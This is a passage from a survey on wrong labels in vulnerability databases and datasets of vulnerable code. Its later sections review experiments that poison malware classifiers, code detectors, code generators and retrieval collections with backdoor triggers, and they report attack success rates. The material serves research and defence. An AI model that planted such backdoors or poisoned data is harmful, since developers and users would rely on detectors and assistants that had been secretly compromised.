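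The NVD dates 1,098 records to New Year's Eve 2004, 45% of the year's total, but Anwar and colleagues estimate that only 175 vulnerabilities became public that day. New Year's Eve was also among the ten busiest dates in three other years. The researchers suggest that the NVD added old records later, when only the year was known. In a test with a cut-off in mid-2004, a flaw disclosed in March but dated 31 December would count as a future one. This accident affected over 900 records in one year, more than twice as many as CNNVD is known to have backdated.

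### Affected versions

The curl case showed how a wrong version range can cause sound code to be labeled "vulnerable" in training data. In *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019) measured how often the NVD's lists of affected versions differ from other descriptions of the same flaws. They compared these lists with 78,296 CVE summaries and 70,569 reports from five websites, covering 1999 to early 2018.

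Most of these descriptions are ordinary prose, so the team built a program to extract the software names and version numbers. One neural network finds the names and numbers, and a second matches each name to its versions. Six people labelled a sample by hand for training and testing. On reports about memory corruption, 94% of the name and version pairs that the program extracted were right, and it found 99% of those present. The team then turned phrases such as "1.4 and earlier" into lists of individual versions and compared these with the NVD's.

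Only 59.8% of the reports and summaries matched the NVD exactly, but in 90%, one list of affected versions included everything in the other. The exact-match rate is low partly because a report counted as a match only if every product in it matched. When products were counted separately, 78% matched exactly. A mismatch is not necessarily an error in the NVD, because a researcher who tested a single version may have reported only that one, while the NVD lists the whole range.

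Agreement also depended on the type of weakness. More than 75% of the reports on SQL injection matched exactly, compared with 48% of those on memory corruption. The hand-labelled sample had a similar gap, with 46% for memory corruption and an average of 62% for the other 12 categories, so the program's mistakes do not explain the difference. Dong and colleagues found that memory corruption flaws are usually more complex and take longer to reproduce, so the NVD is more likely to omit affected versions discovered later. A dataset builder who chose code by its listed version would probably get more wrong labels for memory corruption than for other categories.

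Three researchers spent four months testing 185 versions of seven programs, picked at random from the mismatched cases, to find out which records were right. They read the source code and tried to trigger each flaw. The last two columns below are based on their results.

| Program | Versions listed by the NVD | Versions found vulnerable | Vulnerable but not listed | Listed but not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
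| latex2rtf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| poppler | 34 | 16 | 0 | 18 |
| gif2png | 36 | 13 | 3 | 26 |
| libsndfile | 1 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| openjpeg | 16 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| libav | 47 | 9 | 0 | 38 not tested |
| ImageMagick | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The NVD missed 20 of the 64 vulnerable versions. For the image program ImageMagick, it listed only version 7.0.3.8, which was not vulnerable, and omitted the seven vulnerable versions before it. A dataset built from that entry would have mislabeled all eight versions. The seven cases examined are too few to estimate an error rate, and all come from entries where the sources disagreed, so the NVD as a whole is surely more accurate. Other sources were often wrong too, which limits what comparing databases can establish.

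Many of the discrepancies were avoidable. The NVD had never updated its entries for two thirds of a random sample of 5,000 inconsistent records. For most of those, at least one outside report was already available when the NVD created the entry.

### Names, severity scores and weakness types

Anwar and colleagues checked the standardised fields other than versions, which they skipped because Dong's team had covered them. Their method assumes that the NVD contains the correct information but records it inconsistently. It can therefore find two spellings of one company's name, but not a record that names the wrong company.

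The researchers looked for vendor names that shared letters or products, then checked the likely matches by hand. The software company BEA Systems appeared as `bea` in 171 records and as `bea_systems` in 14 others. Microsoft was sometimes misspelled as `microsft`. Of the 18,991 vendor names, 1,835 referred to only 871 vendors. The errors affected about 3,500 records, or 3% of the total. A scanner that searched only for `bea` would have missed 14 of the company's 185 vulnerabilities without any warning. After the researchers shared their results with NIST, the NVD removed free-form vendor and product names from its data format.

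CVSS version 3 came out in 2015, so about two thirds of the records had only a version 2 severity score. The researchers trained a neural network on the records that had both scores to predict version 3 scores for the rest. Nearly 40% of these older records moved to a different severity level, even with version 2's "High" and the new "Critical" treated as the same. This does not mean that 40% of the old scores were wrong, because the two versions measure severity differently and the network predicted the wrong level for about 14% of the records in its test.

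For detectors, the most important gap was in weakness types, which are needed to measure recall for each class. The NVD had filed 26,312 records under "other" and 7,566 under "no information", and left 1,293 with no entry at all. These made up about a third of the database, years before the backlog that began in 2024. Sometimes the missing type was elsewhere in the same record. CVE-2007-0838, for example, was filed under "other", although an evaluator's comment identified it as CWE-835, an infinite loop. Searching for such codes filled only 5% of the gaps. The researchers also tried to predict the type from the description, but their best model was right only 66% of the time, and they judged it too unreliable to use.

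Neither audit measured how many of the types the NVD assigned were wrong. Dong and colleagues did not examine types, and Anwar and colleagues assumed the existing entries were correct.

### Later comparisons

Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2022) revised *Cleaning the NVD* for a journal but used the same 2018 snapshot, so the new version does not show whether the data had since improved. *Vulnerability Aspects Extraction and Discrepancies Detection across Heterogeneous Threat Intelligence* compared the NVD with three other databases and found widespread disagreement on seven points, including the affected version, the weakness type and the root cause.

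Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD*, using over 500,000 records from the NVD, a Japanese database and China's other national database, CNVD. They found systematic differences in severity scores, disclosure dates and product names, which agrees with the earlier audits. But CNVD is separate from CNNVD, so the study does not test Recorded Future's findings. CNVD also has no CWE field, so Lin and colleagues had to infer weakness types from keywords in its free-text labels. The Japanese database does use CWE. When its types differed from the NVD's, it was usually because it still had an outdated value.

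## Wrong labels in datasets of vulnerable code, 2018–2024

Datasets of vulnerable code contain mistakes carried over from the NVD and others that researchers introduce when they turn fixes into labels. From 2022 on, several teams checked samples by hand against the original fixes and found that many functions labelled "vulnerable" were harmless. Vulnerable code labelled "safe" is harder to find, but in the one project where researchers searched for it at length, most of the known flaws were in files with that label.

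### How the datasets were built

The datasets of 2018 were narrow or relied on automatic tools. VulDeePecker covered two weakness types and mixed real code with artificial examples. The Draper dataset's labels came from three static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Later datasets drew mainly on real fixes.

Devign (2019) contains code from FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. *DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that Devign's builders searched for commits with security keywords, and three security researchers then voted on which of these fixed a vulnerability. The work took about 600 hours. But the researchers voted on whole commits, and every function that an approved commit changed got the label "vulnerable".

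Big-Vul (2020) collected fixes by following the links from CVE records, without a vote. Under the standard labelling described in the first section, about 6% of its 188,636 functions are vulnerable. CVEfixes (2021) applies much the same method to the NVD's records and covers several programming languages.

For DiverseVul (2023), Chen and colleagues collected fixes from two websites that track security bugs. Discussions on these sites may also link to the commit that caused the flaw, so they dropped links from comments with words such as "introduced" and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions. Using the same labelling rule as earlier work, they labelled 18,945 functions as vulnerable and 330,492 as safe, from 797 projects.

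### Harmless functions labelled "vulnerable"

FFmpeg's commit 073c259 shows how labelling every changed function "vulnerable" can produce wrong labels. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) discusses one function the commit changed, `wma_decode_init`, which is part of a Windows Media Audio decoder and calls a vulnerable function, `init_vlc`. The developers changed `wma_decode_init` only to keep it consistent with the repair, but the rule labels its old version vulnerable.

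Other changes have even less to do with a flaw. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports a function labelled "vulnerable" because a developer had replaced a number with a named constant of the same value. Chen and colleagues found that 4% of the "vulnerable" labels they checked in DiverseVul were on functions where the commit had changed only spaces or line breaks.

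To measure how common such errors are, Croft and colleagues drew 70 functions labelled "vulnerable" at random from each of four datasets, Devign, Big-Vul, D2A and Juliet. In D2A, a function counts as vulnerable if a static analyser's warning about it disappeared after a bug fix. Juliet consists of artificial programs written to contain known flaws. Two researchers independently read each fix and judged whether the function was relevant to the flaw.

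"Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets" reports that 20% of the "vulnerable" labels it checked were wrong in Devign, 46% in Big-Vul and 71% in D2A, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points at 90% confidence. It reports no wrong labels in Juliet. The 20–71% range quoted in the first section therefore applies only to functions labelled "vulnerable" in the three real-world datasets.

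The causes differed between datasets. Of the 32 wrong labels in the Big-Vul sample, 15 came from commits that did not fix the reported flaw. Many of these involved the browser Chromium, which supplies 36% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. Chromium's code is not originally hosted on GitHub, and the dataset's builders had matched most of its vulnerability reports to the wrong commits. In D2A, the keyword search often selected harmless commits, for instance because they mentioned "memory", and most of the analyser's warnings were false alarms.

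Three other audits, including *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), checked some of the same datasets. The table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team judged correct.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | – | 24% | 47% |
| Big-Vul | 54% | 25% | – | 39% |
| CVEfixes | – | 52% | – | – |
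| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |
| Functions checked | 70 per dataset | 50 from DiverseVul, 50 from three older datasets together | 50 per dataset | 100 per dataset |

The figures for Devign are too far apart for chance to explain. One reason is that the teams defined a vulnerable function differently. Croft and colleagues accepted a function that calls a vulnerable one, and counted doubtful cases as correct, whereas Ding and colleagues accepted a function only if it was a security risk by itself. This explains only part of the gap. Ding's team judged 58% of its Devign sample irrelevant to security, mostly because the commits had fixed no vulnerability, so the teams evidently also disagreed about what counts as a security fix. Risse and colleagues suggest that Croft's team got a higher figure by including functions labelled "safe", but Croft's team states in its 2023 paper that it did not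 check any.

Croft and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect LineVul, a detector built on a language model for code. They trained it on each dataset and tested it on the hand-checked functions, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones. All these functions had originally been labelled "vulnerable", so precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, was necessarily 100% in the first test. With the corrected labels, it fell to about 71% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 20% on D2A. Of all the hand-checked functions, 80%, 54% and 29% were really vulnerable, so LineVul flagged the mislabelled functions at least as readily as the vulnerable ones. The samples are small, but LineVul seems to have learned to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones.

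### Copies and contradictions

The same audit looked for duplicates, meaning nearly identical functions with the same label. The paper's abstract says duplicates make up 17–99% of the data, but its detailed results work out to 10% for Devign, 17% for Big-Vul, 84% for Juliet and 98% for D2A. D2A's builders recorded each suspicious line separately, so one function could appear many times, and the average function had 57 duplicates.

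As with KDD Cup 99, a model can score well by memorising examples that appear in both the training and test sets. When Croft and colleagues removed these copies from the test set, LineVul's recall on D2A fell from 63% to 5%. Its scores on Big-Vul hardly changed, so near-copies cannot be the main reason those scores are high.

Some exact copies had opposite labels. This affected fewer than 1% of the functions in Devign and Big-Vul, but 47% in D2A. LineVul, trained on D2A with these contradictions left in, found no vulnerable functions, which is the collapse described in the first section. It gave each group of copies the label that most of them had, usually "safe". When the researchers removed the "safe" copies from the contradictory groups, recall rose to 60%. However, this recall was measured against D2A's own labels, most of which were wrong, and the duplicates were still in the data.

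### Vulnerable code labelled "safe"

The label "safe" means only that nobody has reported a flaw yet. If somebody reports one in a "safe" Big-Vul function a year later, the dataset may contain the same code twice, once under each label. Devign also contains some code under both labels, because developers sometimes applied one fix to several branches of a project and the dataset's builders recognised it in only one. The few contradictions in these two datasets reveal only the hidden flaws that somebody later found and the builders happened to collect.

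In *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, Croft, Babar and Chen (2022) searched 22 releases of the Firefox browser for hidden vulnerabilities, which took two researchers over 100 hours. An average release had about 9,600 source files and 103 known vulnerabilities. Mozilla, the browser's maker, disclosed 20 of these with the next release, and developers fixed another 22 without a security notice. The other 61 were latent, meaning that they were already in the code but only came to light in a later release. A dataset built from the notices available at the time would have labelled the 20 disclosed flaws correctly and left the other 83 among the safe files. The true number of hidden flaws is surely higher, because some fixes only add lines, and the researchers could not trace the flaws they fixed back to earlier releases.

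The mislabelling rate r from the first section is therefore about 0.8, and an unweighted classifier would probably flag nothing. The researchers avoided this by weighting the classes equally, so each of the 20 known flaws counted several hundred times as much as a safe file.

Some types of flaw also stayed hidden much longer than others. Buffer overflows, where a program writes or reads past the end of a memory area, stayed hidden for 209 days on average. Use-after-free flaws, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, stayed hidden for 246 days, and improper input validation for only 26. A dataset built at any one time will probably miss a larger share of the types that take longer to find.

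### Random noise and partial repair

Experiments that add artificial label noise usually flip labels at random, which can make noise look less harmful than it is. Suppose a share e of the labels flips in each direction, so that r and s in the first section's formula both equal e. Then, for any e below one half, a function is more likely than not to be labeled "vulnerable" exactly when p, its true probability of being vulnerable, exceeds one half. With unlimited data, an ideal classifier therefore flags the same functions as it would with clean labels. Real detectors have limited data, so this noise will harm them somewhat, but it does not tend to erase the vulnerable class. The noise in the Firefox data, by contrast, goes almost entirely in one direction. Croft and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Pandey and Tripathi added artificial noise to data on ordinary bugs and found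 random forests the most robust type of classifier. Croft and colleagues objected that artificial noise did not settle the problem for real datasets, and used a random forest on the real noise instead.

They trained the detector on one Firefox release and tested it two releases later. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable file above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

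| Training labels | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported at the time | 0.704 | 58% | 2.7% |
| The same, after automatic cleaning | 0.773 | 67% | 3.0% |
| All known flaws, including hidden ones | 0.886 | 73% | 10.0% |

The cleaning method first represents each file as a list of numbers and calculates one average for the vulnerable files and another for the rest. It treats a file in the second group as reliably safe if it is closer to that group's average, and as doubtful otherwise. It then trains a classifier on the vulnerable and reliably safe files and uses it to relabel the doubtful ones. The final detector is trained on the resulting dataset.

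This recovered a little over a third of the difference in AUC between the first and last rows, but the last row probably overstates what perfect labels could achieve. A latent flaw in the training release was often still there two releases later, in almost the same file, so a detector given the correct label might have just recognised the file. Precision also stayed very low after cleaning. Of every 100 flagged files, 97 were not known to be vulnerable, though a few of those may contain undiscovered flaws. Another method, which looks for labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions, brought no significant improvement.

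### PrimeVul and the fall from 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues tried to remove the wrong labels at the source. They merged the commits from Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and a similar dataset, CrossVul, and left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. Their new dataset, PrimeVul, labels a function "vulnerable" under either of two rules:

- The function is the only one that the fixing commit changed.
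- The NVD's description of the flaw names the function, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

In samples of 50, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. The rules left 6,968 vulnerable functions from 755 projects, but they exclude many real flaws. The curl fix, for example, changed two functions in one file, so the rules would reject both unless the NVD's description named one of them. Flaws that span several functions are therefore probably underrepresented. PrimeVul also still labels as "safe" every function that a fix left unchanged, so any hidden flaws in those functions remain mislabeled.

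PrimeVul is also split by time. The oldest 80% of the data is for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and functions from the same commit stay in the same set. Most earlier researchers had split their data at random, so a model could train on a repaired function and then be tested on its older, vulnerable version. Some test functions were also exact copies of training functions, including 12.7% of the vulnerable ones in Big-Vul and 18.9% in CVEfixes.

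The best-known result concerns StarCoder2, a language model for code with seven billion parameters. Trained on Big-Vul, it had an F1 score of 68.26% on Big-Vul's test set and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they differ widely, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. It can, however, get high accuracy by flagging almost nothing when few functions are vulnerable. StarCoder2's accuracy on PrimeVul was 97.09%, but a program that called every function safe would have had 97.3%.

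The fall in F1 can't all be attributed to wrong labels, because several other things changed between the two tests, including the share of functions that are vulnerable. That share is about 6% in Big-Vul but only 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. Suppose a detector has 68% precision and recall on Big-Vul, and its recall and rate of false alarms on safe code stay the same on PrimeVul. Its precision would still drop to about 49%, and its F1 to 57%, only because a smaller share of the functions is vulnerable.

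The training data matters more. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on PrimeVul instead of Big-Vul, its F1 on the same PrimeVul test rose from 3.09% to 18.05%. The 3% figure therefore largely reflects a mismatch between the training and test data. The remaining gap, from 68% to 18%, combines the effects of cleaner labels, removal of copies, a split by time and rarer flaws, which no experiment has separated.

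Chen and colleagues showed that a harder test can lower models' scores even when the labelling rule stays the same. Their models had an F1 of up to 49% when the data was split at random, but a typical F1 was 9.4% when they were tested on projects absent from the training data. The models may have learned each project's conventions, such as its function names, instead of the flaws.

Performance still declines on a measure that does not depend on how rare the flaws are. Ding and colleagues set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measured the share of vulnerable functions it missed. StarCoder2 missed 69% when trained and tested on Big-Vul, and 90% when trained and tested on PrimeVul. The detector was therefore already weak on Big-Vul, the older benchmark, despite its F1 of 68% there.

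Ding's team also introduced a paired test, which a detector passes only if it flags the vulnerable version of a function and clears the repaired one. StarCoder2 passed for 2.3% of 564 pairs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, passed for 12.9% when asked to reason step by step, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. GPT-4 usually failed because it gave both versions the same answer, and it strongly tended to call both vulnerable. When it did distinguish them, it was right for 73 pairs and wrong for 47, a result that chance alone would rarely produce. It therefore had a weak ability to recognise the flaw, and the paper's conclusion that it could not beat chance is too harsh.

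### Whether a function can carry a label at all

Risse and colleagues question the assumption behind all of these audits, that a careful enough expert could label a function correctly. They surveyed 81 papers on machine-learning detectors, published in leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% treated detection as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. Big-Vul and Devign were the most popular datasets, each used in 36 papers. Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul each had more than 100 citations in 2024 alone, and the numbers were rising, but the survey ends that year and so cannot show which datasets are still in use in 2026.

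Their main example is CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in a function in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow. The function divides by a number it receives from the code that calls it, and crashes if that number is zero. There is no vulnerability if every caller checks for zero first, but the function's code doesn't show whether they do.

Two of the researchers examined 300 functions labelled "vulnerable" in Devign, Big-Vul and DiverseVul, and confirmed 151 of them as real sources of a flaw. They found that none of the 151 flaws could be identified from the function's own code alone. Usually the flaw depended on the values that callers passed in or on what another function did. Similarly, much safe code would be vulnerable if other parts of the program called it differently.

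This is hard to reconcile with the audit by Chen and colleagues, who accepted 60% of the labels in their DiverseVul sample even though they also rejected a label if the function contained only part of the flaw and nobody could recognise the flaw from that part. The two teams probably meant different things by recognising a flaw. An expert can see that a division without a check for zero is suspicious, and Chen's team seems to have accepted that suspicion as enough. Risse's team required certainty that the division could cause a crash.

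If 60% of functions with a certain kind of missing check are vulnerable, flagging them all is useful, even though the code alone cannot settle any single case. Function-level labels are therefore still meaningful despite the finding of Risse and colleagues, but in such uncertain cases fewer wrong labels are enough to mislead a classifier. By the formula in the first section, a classifier stops flagging functions with p = 0.6 once a sixth of the vulnerable ones are labeled "safe", whereas for clear-cut cases it takes half.

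Risse and colleagues also trained a simple classifier using only the number of times each word occurs in a function. These counts don't record the order of statements, so the classifier had no information about whether a check came before or after a dangerous operation. They report that it still scored about as well as the best published detectors on these datasets. High scores are therefore possible without any analysis of how the code works, and a good result on Devign or Big-Vul is weak evidence that a detector finds vulnerabilities.

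Ding and colleagues agree that it may be impossible to judge a function in isolation, and recommend giving detectors more of the surrounding program. PrimeVul includes the details of each commit so that other researchers can retrieve that code.

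## Experiments with deliberate poisoning, 2020–2026

Most wrong labels in datasets of vulnerable code are accidental, but an attacker could choose examples to corrupt. Since 2020, several teams have tested how few corrupted examples an attack would need. They have poisoned detectors, models that write code, and reference collections that models consult while working. Results for one target do not necessarily hold for the others, because making a code generator write a flaw is different from making a detector overlook one.

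### What the attacker controls

In most of the experiments, the attacker plants a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer the attacker wants when its input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. For a detector, that answer is "safe". The attacker wants the model to classify all other inputs normally so that nobody looks for a fault.

A backdoor differs slightly from a systematic blind spot, which needs no trigger. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews 68 papers on attacks and defences, and defines a poisoned sample in its glossary as one that contains a trigger. Most of the research is therefore about backdoors and is only indirectly relevant to blind spots.

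The experiments also differ in who sets the labels. In the malware experiments, the attacker can submit files but antivirus engines label them, so every poisoned file must actually be harmless to be labeled "benign". Researchers call this a clean-label attack. In the main experiment on detectors of vulnerable code, the attacker also sets the labels.

### Malware classifiers

Security companies train malware classifiers on files from sharing platforms that anyone can submit to. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tested how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker adds an unusual combination of features to harmless programs and submits them. A classifier trained on these files learns to associate the combination with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same combination to malware so that the classifier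 labels it harmless.

The main test used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, each summarised in 2,351 features. The researchers trained a classifier based on decision trees on data that included 6,000 poisoned programs, or 1% of the total, with a trigger of eight features. They then added the trigger to malware that a clean classifier had caught, and the poisoned classifier detected less than 3% of it. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average.

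That attacker knew the model and the training data, and could change any feature. But Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could change in an arbitrary Windows program without breaking it, and the attack became much weaker as they added limits of this kind.

| Attacker | Poisoned share of training data | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the model and data, can change any feature | 1% | under 3% |
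| Can change 17 features and query the model | 1% | 45% |
| Can change 17 features, has a fifth of the data and no access to the model, uses a less conspicuous trigger | 1% | about 89% |
| Same as the row above | 4% | about 60% |

The clean-label attack also assumes that antivirus engines will label harmless programs containing the trigger as benign, which they may not always do. When the researchers attacked a neural network instead, a version trained on unpoisoned data often classified harmless programs with the more conspicuous triggers as malware. If antivirus engines did the same, these programs would enter the training data labeled "malicious" and the attack would fail.

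This backdoor protects any malware that carries the trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, pointed out that a malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware, and that a backdoor for a single malware family might be harder to notice. They designed a trigger that works only in combination with characteristics the chosen family already has, so it should have no effect in other malware.

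Yang and colleagues used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data, about 100 harmless apps, and attacked ten families in turn. Five of the results show the range:

| Protected family | Samples | Family's triggered malware that passed as benign | Other triggered malware that passed | Overall F1 on ordinary apps |
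|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 98% | 18% | 0.927 |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 93% | 9% | 0.925 |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74% | 12% | 0.923 |
| Revmob | 631 | 86% | 62% | 0.925 |
| Cussul | 117 | 92% | 66% | 0.927 |

The clean classifier had an F1 of 0.926, close enough to the backdoored classifier's score that the overall score did not reveal the attack. The backdoor was very selective for Leadbolt but not for Cussul, where two thirds of other malware with the trigger also evaded detection.

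Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to planting a blind spot, but it still depends on a trigger. Yang and colleagues intended the classifier to keep detecting the family's malware when the trigger was absent. The F1 score is not enough to confirm that it did, because the 34 Plankton samples are only 0.2% of the malware, and missing them all would hardly change the score. Recall for each family on samples without the trigger would show whether the classifier still detected them.

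These figures also come from a setting that favoured the attacker, who had the full training data and a local model of the same design. With only 10% of the data, success on the chosen family was still 95% for Mobisec, a small family, but fell to 75% for Leadbolt and 49% for Tencentprotect. The researchers also split the apps at random, not by date, so they did not test whether the backdoor still works as software changes. The figures describe changes to lists of features, though Yang and colleagues report that the attack also worked when they put the trigger into functioning apps.

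### Detectors of vulnerable code

*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents CodePoisoner, an attack on models that process source code. The attacker does not know the model's design but controls less than 3% of its training data. The attacker might publish code that dataset builders later collect, or a poisoned copy of a well-known benchmark. The triggers are harmless details such as an unusual name, and the code still compiles.

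To test detection, the researchers poisoned 2% of the Devign dataset, whose labels several audits have since found unreliable. They trained two models on it, a small neural network called TextCNN and a language model for code called CodeBERT. Adding a trigger changed the answer from "defective" to "non-defective" in 89 to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of trigger. Accuracy on ordinary code stayed within about one percentage point of the 60% and 63% that the models reached when trained on clean data.

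Those accuracies are low for a choice between two answers, so many of the functions that the poisoned model flagged must have been false alarms. Li and colleagues calculated the success rate over all the functions it flagged before they added the trigger, whether or not the functions were really defective. The experiment therefore shows that the trigger controls the model's output, but not how many real vulnerabilities an attacker could hide from a detector that was good at finding them.

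The backdoor's trigger was also meant to make the detector label any function safe, whatever its type of weakness. The experiment did not include an attempt to make the detector miss only one type. Filters can remove some poisoned code before training, but the accuracy of the filter in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) fell as low as 60.9% on an unfamiliar attack.

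### Targeted poison compared with random errors

Poisoning 0.1 to 2% of a dataset can be enough to make a classifier miss a class of vulnerability. An ideal classifier loses a class only when half its vulnerable examples are labeled "safe", but this threshold applies to the examples the model can't tell apart, not to the whole dataset.

Suppose n training examples with a certain set of features have the correct label "vulnerable", and an attacker adds m examples with the same features and the label "safe". An ideal classifier then gives such an example a probability of

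n / (n + m)

of being vulnerable, and flags it only if n is greater than m. A trigger is a feature that almost never occurs in ordinary code, so n is close to zero and a small m is enough. Real models need more than a handful of examples, because they must learn that the trigger outweighs every other sign of a flaw. But the number depends little on how much clean data surrounds the poison.

An attacker who wants to plant a blind spot without a trigger has to outnumber the correct examples of the class with mislabeled ones. In the first section's example, changing 50 labels was enough to hide a class of 100 functions. An attacker who could only add examples would need 100 new ones that look the same and are labeled "safe". If the collection's 10,000 vulnerable functions were 6% of all its functions, as in Big-Vul, those 100 additions would be 0.06% of the data. They would have almost no effect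 if they were spread evenly over all the classes.

Accidental errors in existing datasets support this. Croft and colleagues judged 46% of the "vulnerable" labels in their Big-Vul sample wrong, which works out to almost 3% of all functions in the dataset. That is more than the 2% that Li and colleagues poisoned, but the accidental errors don't let anyone disable a detector trained on Big-Vul with a single chosen word. They mostly push detectors towards false alarms rather than missed vulnerabilities, and no single feature links them all.

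A blind spot for a class of vulnerability, such as SQL injection, is also easier to find than a backdoor. Measuring the detector's recall for that class on correctly labelled functions would reveal the blind spot, but the same test can miss a backdoor because the test functions do not contain the trigger.

The calculation shows why concentration matters, but it assumes an ideal classifier, so it can't be used to predict how many examples a particular detector would need. The experiments above don't test the effect of concentration directly, because they compare poisoned models with clean ones, not with models trained on an equal number of random errors.

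### Models that write code

In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2024), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues poisoned models that turn English descriptions into a few lines of Python. They replaced secure code in the training data with insecure versions, leaving the descriptions unchanged and using no trigger. The attack covered 24 weakness types in three groups: mishandled input, insecure configuration, and poor data protection.

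With 20 poisoned examples (2.9% of the training data), 6% to 41% of answers were vulnerable, depending on the model and the group. CodeT5+, a model with 220 million parameters, had the highest rate, on mishandled input. Without poisoning, no answers were vulnerable. With 40 poisoned examples (5.8% of the data), the highest rate rose to 81%.

The 41% is 14 insecure answers out of 34, not the share of insecure code in everything the model wrote. All 34 responded to descriptions that the researchers chose because they were likely to lead to that kind of flaw. With so few answers, chance alone could move the figure by more than 15 percentage points either way.

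The poison was also more concentrated than the 2.9% suggests. The dataset had 73 examples each for insecure configuration and data protection. If the 33 test descriptions for each group came from the same pool, as the counts suggest, about 40 of each were left for training. In that case, the 20 poisoned examples made up about half of the relevant group, and the 40 in the strongest attack made up all of it. This fits the calculation above, in which the effect depends on the poisoned share of the class rather than of the whole dataset.

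Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the type of weakness did not influence the attack's success, but success averaged 28.5% for data protection and 18.9% for mishandled input. They attribute the gap to length, since insecure code for data protection is shorter and easier for a model to reproduce. A detector does not have to reproduce code, so there is no reason to expect the same order in attacks on detectors.

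The attacker has far more control in *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), taking an open model, training it further on purpose-made data, and publishing the result as a helpful coding assistant. The trigger is the formatting style of the developer's existing code. Many projects enforce a particular style automatically, so the developer supplies the trigger without knowing it.

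Tran and colleagues report that one such model, with 32 billion parameters, wrote code with improper input validation in 95% of cases when the style matched. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by only a few points. But the training sets contained between 13,638 and 32,706 samples for each of the five weakness types, and the attacker ran the whole training process. The experiment therefore shows what a dishonest model publisher could do, but not what someone could achieve by secretly adding records to another person's dataset.

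The style trigger suggests a risk for detectors that Tran and colleagues did not test. A detector that learned to treat one common coding style as a sign of safe code could miss flaws in every project that used that style, and nobody would have to insert anything into the code under test.

A study of general language models used the smallest proportion of poisoned training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text. The backdoor was a simple one that made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

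A constant number of poisoned examples makes sense when the trigger is a phrase that ordinary text never contains, because more clean text adds no examples that contradict the poison. A larger collection of code, however, will usually contain more correctly labelled SQL injection, so an attacker trying to create a blind spot for that flaw would need more poison as well. Making a model produce gibberish is also a much cruder change than making it misjudge one type of flaw while still judging similar code correctly. The figure of 250 is therefore a reason not to rely on a dataset's size for protection, but it is not an estimate of how much poison it would take to blind a detector.

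### Poisoned reference material

Some coding assistants search a collection of examples before they answer and add the best matches to the request. An attacker who can add examples to that collection can influence the answer without changing the model. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko tested this in *CodePoisonRAG* (September 2026) with 12,053 repaired functions from ReposVul, a dataset of vulnerability fixes. They added 85 poisoned functions, 0.7% of the total. Each was written for one expected programming task and contained one of ten weakness types and a comment falsely claiming that the code was secure.

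The attacker in this experiment cannot see the victim's collection, search system or model, and has to guess which tasks developers will ask about. An attack counts as successful only if the search returns the poisoned function and the model's answer contains the chosen weakness. The search returned the right poisoned function among its top three results for all 85 tasks. The table shows how many answers contained the weakness. For comparison, it also shows how many of Code Llama's answers contained it when the researchers supplied repaired code instead.

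| Weakness type | Tasks | Qwen 3.5 | Code Llama | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Code Llama, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
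| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Reads or writes outside a buffer (CWE-119) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
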